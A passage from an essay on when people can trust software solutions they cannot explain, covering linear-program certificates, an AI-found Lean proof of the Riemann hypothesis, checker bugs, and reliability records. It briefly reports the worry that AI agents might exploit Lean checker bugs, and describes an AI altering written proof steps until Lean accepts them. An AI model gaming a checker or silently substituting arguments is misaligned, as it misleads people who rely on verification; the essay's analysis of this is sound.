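- The filling line runs for six hours, and paint takes one hour per batch and varnish three, so x + 3y ≤ 6.
- There is enough pigment for three batches of paint, so x ≤ 3.

The software recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which earns $11,000. The manager can easily confirm that this plan respects all three limits. To show that no other plan earns more, the software adds a certificate: take the first limit twice and the third once. Adding them up gives

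2(x + y) + x = 3x + 2y ≤ 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

The left side equals the profit, so no plan that respects the limits can earn more than $11,000. The manager doesn't need to know whether the software compared thousands of plans or made a lucky guess. Every problem of this type, known as a linear program, has such a certificate if it has a best plan, and checking the certificate takes only multiplication and addition, even with a million variables.

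The certificate is a poor guide to why the factory can't earn more. It uses the tank and pigment limits, which suggests that a bigger tank would help. But an equally valid certificate adds two-thirds of the filling-line limit to seven-thirds of the pigment limit, giving 3x + 2y ≤ 4 + 7 = 11, which suggests that the filling line is the problem. Enlarging either one alone would not raise earnings, because the other would still prevent a second batch of varnish. With a tank for five batches and nine hours on the filling line, the factory could make three batches of paint and two of varnish and earn $13,000.

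The certificate also doesn't show that the limits describe the real factory. If varnish actually takes four hours per batch, the recommended plan needs seven hours on a line that runs for six. The factory can't carry out that plan, even though the arithmetic is still valid.

Other certificates explain an answer as well as prove it. Suppose a program has to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they dislike, and it reports that this is impossible. If its certificate names three guests who all dislike one another, anyone can see that two of them would have to share a table.

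Some correct solutions may not have short proofs. A delivery route for twenty customers proves that a route of that length exists, but computer scientists have long doubted that there is always a short proof that no shorter route exists.

An answer that nobody can prove right may still be open to disproof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare language models on problems that people can no longer grade. Rival models search each answer for a specific mistake, such as a step with a counterexample. Other models judge whether the complaint is valid, and if they disagree, people decide. A valid complaint shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may survive only because the rival models missed its mistakes.

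### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, has not been proved, but a proof could show that it is true without explaining why. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly one half.

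On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. It is correct, and mathematicians have accepted it.

Alpöge published no paper that people could read. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 520 days, and mathematicians usually read proofs much more slowly.

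Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on how densely spheres can be packed, explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. If a step derives B from "A" and "if A, then B", the checker confirms that both are earlier results and that A is the same statement in each. The check doesn't depend on why anyone would want B. As with the factory's certificate, checking the proof is mechanical even if finding it takes great ingenuity.

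### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to judge a theorem that comes with Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People should ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

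The formal statement can be subtly wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, that version is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the checker.

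In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and says that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the first question had an unusually clear answer. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, points out that the hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had described this formal statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have chosen an easier version to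 prove.

The statement is also short, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it in full. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the function normally has no value there. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had vetted.

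Other theorems take much more reading to check what they state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. Buzzard said that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

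Answering the second question mainly takes computing power. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. He declined to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes. Within a day of the Riemann release, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof.

The third question matters because long code can redefine familiar terms. For example, a file could redefine the zeta function and then prove something trivial about it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

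A proof might also assume what it is supposed to show. Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines require that a proof use only Lean's standard axioms. The Riemann proof uses only three axioms, all standard.

To answer the fourth question, people ran the proof through several checkers. In case the original files contained something malicious, they used an export, a file of about 62 gigabytes that holds raw proof steps and can't run any code. A checker called nanoda, written in a different programming language from Lean's own, accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

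A checker called lean4lean reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, which a newer version supported.

### A shorter proof and the first guide

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the shorter edition through six checkers, and after five hours all six had accepted it.

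Human understanding lagged well behind. Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof on 22 November, written with the help of several AI models. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, and how that inequality follows from 13 further claims. The guide doesn't prove any of the 13 outright, but it marks where it relies on the Lean code and works through the simplest case in full. A mathematician could learn the outline of the argument from the guide but would still have to rely on Lean for much of it.

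Torres writes that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo on the same day that Alpöge's proof appeared. Masullo wrote the draft without AI and claimed to prove the same generalized hypothesis. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. People could follow Masullo's argument closely enough to look for mistakes, but that didn't guarantee it was right.

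### Bugs in the checkers

Anyone who accepts the Riemann proof without reading it has to trust the checkers, which had already failed once that year. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

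Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean gives every object a type, such as "whole number" or "proof of this statement", and its checker, called the kernel, rejects steps in which the types don't match. In one rare kind of definition, part of the input disappeared before the kernel checked it. Someone could hide a mismatch there and prove a false statement, from which Lean can derive anything. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

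The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of a second, unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so the latest version would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. A second checker gives much less protection if it has the same flaws as the first.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls another worry, that AI agents might look for such bugs in Lean instead of proving what people asked them to prove. But Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit them without being told to.

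Breitner responded to the bugs by creating con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof of its reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided standard set theory is. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the false disproof.

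The compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a runnable program, could still introduce a mistake, and so could the software that supports the program while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same mistake is unlikely to affect both languages.

This is somewhat circular, because Lean's own kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. A false theorem could pass both checkers only if a kernel bug had hidden a flaw in con-leche and the theorem exploited that flaw as well as a kernel bug. Claude helped produce both the Riemann proof and con-leche, so it matters that the proof also passed nanoda and Lean's kernel.

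Readers of the 17 million lines would probably have given much weaker assurance than these checkers. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none came with Lean code.

### When the written argument differs from the proof

A proof that people can't read is easier to accept if it comes with a readable paper, but the proof may not support the paper's claims. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow, driven by a suitable force, can break down after a finite time. OpenAI published a written argument and a Lean version that AI had produced.

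Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a valid formal proof can differ from the informal argument it was meant to translate. Their first example is the school-level claim that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>. That factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When asked to turn the faulty argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

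Lean correctly accepted this proof, because the claim is true, but its acceptance did not confirm the written argument.

The differences in the Navier–Stokes papers are more technical. One written lemma limits how sharply an equation's solution can vary, given how sharply its input varies. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean results are weaker because they use m + 5 and so assume more about the input. The two arguments also sum different infinite series, whose terms shrink with the third power of frequency in the paper and the fourth power in Lean.

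Another estimate, on the effect of pressure, differs in both conclusion and method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't show that the written argument is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem itself.

The mismatch arises because the AI uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean version until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong or hard to formalize, the AI can replace it with another that works. This meets the specification, which is to prove the theorem in Lean, but it defeats the purpose if people wanted to find out whether the paper's reasoning was sound.

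Mathematicians who only want to use the theorem lose nothing, but someone who wants to apply the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's argument independently.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English would not remove the problem, because someone would then have to confirm that the translation was faithful. The same problem will apply to Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof as it grows, though so far the guide has the advantage of listing its own gaps.

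Software can therefore give both a certificate and an explanation without either supporting the other. If a planner proved its route optimal and then gave an invented reason for choosing it, the driver could trust the route but not the reason.

### The four-colour theorem

Half a century earlier, mathematicians had argued about a proof that nobody could fully read. By the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all possible maps to a set of cases too large for anyone to check by hand and having a computer check them.

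The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could in principle check every step of a proof. Anyone who accepted this one had to rely partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, which made the theorem more like the result of an experiment.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, describe the dispute as one over whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown that it was true. They think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both that strategy and the program that checked the cases. A proof by AI may have no strategy that anyone understands.

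The Riemann proof falls between these two. Alpöge guided the early approach and can answer some questions about it, but Claude did much of the later work, so people understand less of the proof's strategy than they did of Appel and Haken's. The evidence that it is correct, however, is stronger than theirs was in 1976. Their program was written for one problem, whereas the Riemann proof was accepted by several different Lean checkers, which had already handled a large library of mathematics. The four-colour theorem was not formally verified until 2005, according to the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

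Tymoczko's point still applies, since confidence in the checkers rests partly on experience with computers. But confidence in an ordinary proof also rests on experience with careful authors and referees, who sometimes miss mistakes. If reliance on experience disqualified a proof, it would disqualify long proofs by people too.

### Verified but not yet understood

The mathematician Terence Tao uses the word "digested" for results that people have absorbed. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results, all proved with heavy use of AI, from most to least digested:

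| Result | Lean proof | What people could read on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flows under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down with no outside force | Yes | A proof written for people |
| Flows under the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down with no outside force | Yes | A paper with a broadly clear strategy that still needs a proper write-up |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Only the Lean code |

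The order reflects how much people can learn from each proof, not how likely each result is to be true, since all three have formal proofs. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, though he noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

A result can be easy to check but hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a certain quantity calculated from a polynomial map was a nonzero constant, another polynomial map could always undo the first. In July 2026, people using an AI model announced a counterexample in three dimensions. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief calculation confirms it. Tao still thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and worked through it in writing to make sense of it.

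Chuma and colleagues also summarize Tao's concern that such results lead to little further work. The people who prompted the AI often can't answer questions or give talks about what it found, so there are fewer seminars and collaborations, and fewer newcomers join the field. This is one mathematician's observation rather than a measurement. Chuma and colleagues also promote their own memory technology as part of the remedy.

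How much this matters depends on why people wanted the result. Days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that an answer would not radically change weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can do. Much of the problem's value lay in the advances that work on it might inspire, and Tao feared that a solution mostly generated by AI could spoil the problem for that purpose.

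A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful even to people who never learned it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and a proof would establish all of them. But a number theorist who wanted to apply the proof's methods to another problem would have to understand them first.

In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular math videos, reports that many mathematicians think proofs were always a proxy for understanding. A person who found a proof usually understood something new, so rewarding proofs also rewarded understanding. AI has weakened that connection. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have earned credit for proving open problems.

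Heidari and Mohseni make a similar distinction for science as a whole. A finding is verified when researchers have checked it by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood when members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it, and keep the skills to do so. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for handling findings that people have verified but don't yet understand:

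1. A paper that reports a result found by AI should state whether anyone can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so.
3. Funders and institutions should treat explaining such findings as research in its own right, and pay for it and give credit for it.
4. Researchers should first explain findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that bear on human choices about what research is for.

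The first rule would be easy to follow for the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem could be labeled as formally proved but so far only partly explained. The second rule would produce a great many notices, because so many theorems depend on the hypothesis. Readers would learn little from them about whether those theorems are true, since the proof is already very secure, but they would see how much mathematics depends on an argument few people can explain.

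Heidari and Mohseni don't want people to wait for understanding before they use a verified finding. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and trials can show that a drug is effective before anyone can say why. Their rules therefore don't support the claim that people need an explanation before they can trust a solution.

They come closer when they argue that AI that has been accurate so far may go wrong in a new field, so people need human understanding as a check until they can confirm its reliability independently. This is a good reason to want understanding where no other check exists. It has less force for a theorem in Lean, because the checkers don't depend on the AI's past reliability.

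### Proof and the premise about explanation

The argument for requiring explanations depends on its third premise, that when a solution looks wrong, only an explanation can outweigh that evidence of error. This premise is false for correctness relative to a specification. Suppose 95% of a system's strange outputs are wrong, and a checker accepts every correct output but only one wrong output in 10,000. Out of 100,000 strange outputs, the checker accepts all 5,000 correct ones and about ten of the 95,000 wrong ones, so an accepted output has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong, however odd it looks. As with any test, this holds only if the system has not learned to exploit the checker.

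People still need explanations to improve on a plan, even when a proof has convinced them to trust it. The factory's manager could trust the plan completely and still buy a bigger tank that added no profit, if no one had explained that the filling line, as well as the tank, prevents a second batch of varnish.

Proofs also depend on someone choosing the right specification. The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century, and experts had written and checked the formal statement before anyone had a proof. But a factory manager may have to write new limits whenever a machine or recipe changes, often with nobody to review them.

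An explanation can help the manager find a mistake in those limits. If the explanation is that the plan only just fits because varnish takes three hours on the filling line, a manager who knows it takes four will see the problem at once. The manager could also find the error by reading the list of limits, but a real factory may have thousands of them, and with the explanation the manager knows which one to check.

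## Can a record of reliability replace an explanation?

Few solutions found by automated search come with a proof. Nobody can prove, for example, that a treatment will help the next patient or that a delivery van will avoid traffic. Without a proof, people have to judge a solution largely by the software's past performance, which is the usual source of extrinsic trust. But an unexpected solution is unlike most of the solutions in that record.

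### Reliable processes

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend trust in computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could not justifiably believe most of what they learn from simulations. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement and propose computational reliabilism, the view that a belief in a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

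The view is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used an espresso machine as an example. A poor machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine made the cup, the next cup will probably be good too. The drinker can expect this without knowing how the machine works.

Scientists still need grounds for calling a simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek list four:

- Verification and validation: programmers check that the software correctly solves its mathematical model, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
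- Robustness analysis: researchers build several different models and see whether they all give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a simplification in one of them.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: methods that work well tend to survive, and programmers drop those that fail.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the simulation and its results. This is a rather weak ground on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

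Some of these are much better grounds than others for trusting an unexpected solution. Verification covers strange outputs as well as ordinary ones. If the program behind a chess endgame table works backwards from checkmate correctly, its baffling moves are as sound as its obvious ones. Researchers can also apply robustness analysis to a single strange result, for example by testing an odd antenna in a second simulator that other people wrote. A history of success is weaker evidence because it consists mostly of ordinary outputs, and expert judgment counts against an unexpected solution almost by definition.

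Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a similar one. *From understanding to justifying* applies this view to forensic evidence and adds that it allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. If those errors are mostly in the surprising outputs, a program that is reliable overall can still get many of those outputs wrong.

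A high score can also mislead people about what a program has learned. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photos to separate people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photo from each group, it would correctly tell which was which about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

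Durán argues that the score still gave nobody a reason to believe a person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that nobody can read from a face. In this newer version of computational reliabilism, the indicators of reliability therefore include how well a program's concepts fit established science and whether other researchers have debated and replicated its results. These extra indicators rule out the face classifier, but they could also count against a genuine discovery, which may not fit established knowledge well at first.

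### Treatments that nobody could explain

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to medicine. They imagine an opaque program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can take the place of reliability. A tool that explains dose-AI is usually another program, and the doctor needs some reason to think that its heatmap or decision tree describes dose-AI correctly. If nobody can follow the explaining tool either, the doctor has to decide whether to trust two opaque programs. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation from such a tool can improve users' working understanding and make clinicians who use the software more accurate.

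The philosopher Alex London argues from the history of medicine that accuracy often matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century because there is evidence that it helps patients, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

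*Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London's conclusion that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task". Critics reply that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, which makes it dangerous if nobody can interpret it. For example, the pneumonia program that rated asthma patients as low-risk made accurate predictions, but doctors could not safely use them to decide whom to send home. London answers that people should use a program only for the exact task on which they have tested it. London also calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients can expect other benefits that make up for any lost accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

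The comparison with lithium is weaker for surprising outputs. A trial of lithium tests the drug on patients like those who will later take it, but a trial of dose-AI would mostly test doses that doctors would have chosen anyway. To learn about the surprising doses, researchers would have to study cases in which dose-AI's dose differed from the doctor's. They could choose between the two doses at random and compare how the patients did. But such a trial is hard to justify unless the doctors are unsure which dose is better, which they won't be if they think dose-AI's dose is a mistake.

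### A double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more of opaque software than of people. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realizing it, then give a sensible reason that had little to do with the decision. Yet a committee of the UK House of Lords wanted to bar AI systems from decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the systems could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues object that this standard, which people don't meet either, could keep the most accurate systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

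They support a right to an explanation and do not conclude that a good record is enough. They think software should explain itself as people do to one another, by giving reasons without detailing the software's internal workings.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that they are all opaque in much the same way. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas AI systems change fast and have different designs, data and goals, so they may go wrong in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

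Hill allows that there might be no relevant difference between opaque AI and people if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly as people do and had proved as predictable over a long time. So the disagreement is partly about whether the software people use now has a long enough record.

### Three hundred surprising answers

Suppose a program has given 1,000 answers, of which five were wrong and 20 surprised the experts. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, but the error rate among the surprising answers could be anywhere from zero, if none of the five errors were among them, to 25%, if all five were.

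People therefore have to count the surprising answers separately, and there are few of them. Suppose they check *n* surprising answers and find no errors. If the true error rate among such answers is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

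Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The table uses the exact formula and assumes that 2% of all answers are surprising.

| Surprising answers checked, all correct | Upper bound on their error rate | Answers screened to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 250 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 15,000 |
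| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |

Suppose a program has given 1,000 answers without an error, and only 20 of them were surprising. At 95% confidence, its overall error rate is at most 0.3%, but its error rate on surprising answers could be as high as 14%.

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 surprising answers, all of them correct. An expert who spends a minute on each answer needs 250 hours to find that many among 15,000, and then someone has to check the 300. If one is wrong, the test requires 473 surprising answers, which means looking through about 24,000 in total. Good software can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 answers in a row right.

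People need a longer record when the stakes are higher. If a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, five surprising answers without an error are enough, because a program that was right only half the time would get five in a row right about 3% of the time. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, people need 299 surprising answers without an error.

The calculation also depends on future surprising answers resembling past ones. If 300 routes all look unusual because they avoid the same difficult junction, they amount to little more than one test, and they are weak evidence about a route that looks unusual because it crosses a river twice.

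Human experts would rarely pass the stricter test either. Suppose a consultant has made 2,000 diagnoses, 40 of which surprised colleagues, and all 40 proved right. The upper bound on the error rate for surprising diagnoses is still about 7%. Hospitals don't dismiss consultants for having too few surprising diagnoses on record, which gives some support to Zerilli and colleagues. However, colleagues can ask the consultant to explain the next surprising diagnosis.

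A team's record of working with the software can be more informative about surprising answers than the software's own record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone, as a further indicator of reliability. A team that always accepts the software's answers does only as well as the software. To do better, a team has to reject enough wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, so a record of doing better is evidence that its members handle disagreements with the software well. That record may not predict how well a new team will do.

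### Records that go out of date

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply to Durán and Jongsma that a program may be reliable only at a particular place and time. They imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when their scans are unclear, the program rightly leans towards a serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program may still lean the same way and lead some patients to have operations they don't need.

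The program's record might not reveal unnecessary operations, because a patient who is well after one looks the same in the record as a patient whose life the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials can reveal such overtreatment.

They also note that aspirin works today as it always has, while many opaque programs change as they receive new information. If a program gives 1,000 answers a week and 2% are surprising, people need 15 weeks to collect 299 surprising answers. If the developers update it every eight weeks, people have only 160 by then, enough for an upper bound of 1.9% on the error rate, and must start again. Developers can run the new version on the old cases if they have kept them and know the right answers, but it may give surprising answers to other questions.

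A record from one place may not apply in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. But agreement with doctors is a poor test of surprising recommendations, because they differ from the doctors' judgment even when they are correct.

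Some results take years to appear. If a hospital judges a program by how many patients survive for five years, the developers will probably have replaced the program by the time the hospital has the results. And if doctors reject all the surprising recommendations, they may never find out which ones would have worked, so they have no more reason to accept the next one.

### Expert checks and accountability

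In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that experts should verify the outputs of opaque AI systems instead of trying to explain them to users. They compare users to patients, who take prescriptions without understanding the pharmacology because they trust their doctors and pharmacists. Their proposals include standard tests for each field, expert review panels, certificates that document a system's performance under controlled conditions, and audit trails that track how accurate its predictions turn out to be.

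Such checks could produce much better records than most software has now. But Afroogh and colleagues define verification as testing predictions against both established knowledge and real-world outcomes, and when a surprising solution is correct, the two tests can give opposite results. A panel of Go professionals would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played, but AlphaGo's win was evidence for the move. A certification scheme would need a rule for which test takes priority, and if outcomes do, the experts may have to wait a long time for them.

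Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against the idea that AI systems could verify their own outputs. Like Afroogh and colleagues, they want human experts involved. They write that even if an AI system could check itself perfectly, high-stakes decisions would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it.

The same objection applies to a record of reliability. Suppose dose-AI gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, and a patient receives that dose. The record is evidence that the hospital was reasonable to use the program, but it does not settle who must answer to the patient. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can take that responsibility without understanding the program's inner workings, as they already do with MRI scanners.

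Liu and colleagues propose that experts record what they have checked in "knowledge objects". Each contains a claim, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it holds and the name of whoever validated it. In their example, a senior engineer validates a warning about a way of managing database connections on busy web services. Weeks later, a colleague finds an exception and adds it. People faced with a surprising output could use these records to see whether anyone had checked a similar case and under what conditions.

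People can also disagree about how to act on a reliable prediction. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it reports a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and put the baby's safety first, so a longer record of correct predictions would not settle their disagreement.

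### When a record is enough

A record of reliability is most likely to be enough when people make the decision often, can reverse it and soon learn the result. If a delivery company plans 1,000 routes a day and 2% look unusual, it can compare about 20 unusual routes a day with the ones the drivers would have chosen, and check 300 in 15 days. If 10% of the unusual routes were wrong, the company would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error on the first day, after wasting some fuel.

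A hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year with dose-AI would see only 20 surprising doses a year, so it would need 15 years to collect 300. The hospital could not undo an overdose. Fifty such hospitals could collect 300 cases in about four months by sharing their records, although the results might take much longer to appear and might differ between hospitals. For an air-defence system that reports approaching missiles, there may never have been a real attack to test it on.

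Fast, frequent results are not enough if one error can be ruinous. A trading program may make thousands of decisions a day and learn the result of each within minutes. After 299 surprising trades without a loss, its owners would know that fewer than about 1% of such trades lose money. But that record would not rule out a one-in-1,000 chance of a trade that could bankrupt the firm. The owners could limit the size of each trade so that the firm could survive any losses while the record grew.

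Where mistakes are tolerable, people can start by checking every surprising output, then check a smaller sample as the record improves. They can go back to checking them all after a software update or a change in conditions.

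## How can software explain a solution that its user believes is wrong?

A solution usually looks wrong to a user because it conflicts with something they believe, so a useful explanation has to address that belief. The robot vacuum cleaner described earlier would have explained its running costs by stating its goals, which would have suited owners who had not thought about tripping hazards. A user who already knows those goals and still objects needs a different explanation.

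Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose a way for planning software to explain a plan that its user believes is wrong. The planner and the user each have their own model of the task, including what each action costs. The planner's best plan looks wrong to the user if another plan is better in the user's model. The explanation is a set of changes to the user's model that make the planner's plan the best one in that model too.

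### The broken lift

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. A nurse expects it to take the lift and arrive in 8 minutes, but its screen shows a 12-minute route over a footbridge. The nurse knows of one other route, through the basement, and believes it takes 14 minutes. The nurse is unaware of three facts:

- The lift is broken.
- A new door has shortened the basement route to 10 minutes.
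- The basement is closed for cleaning.

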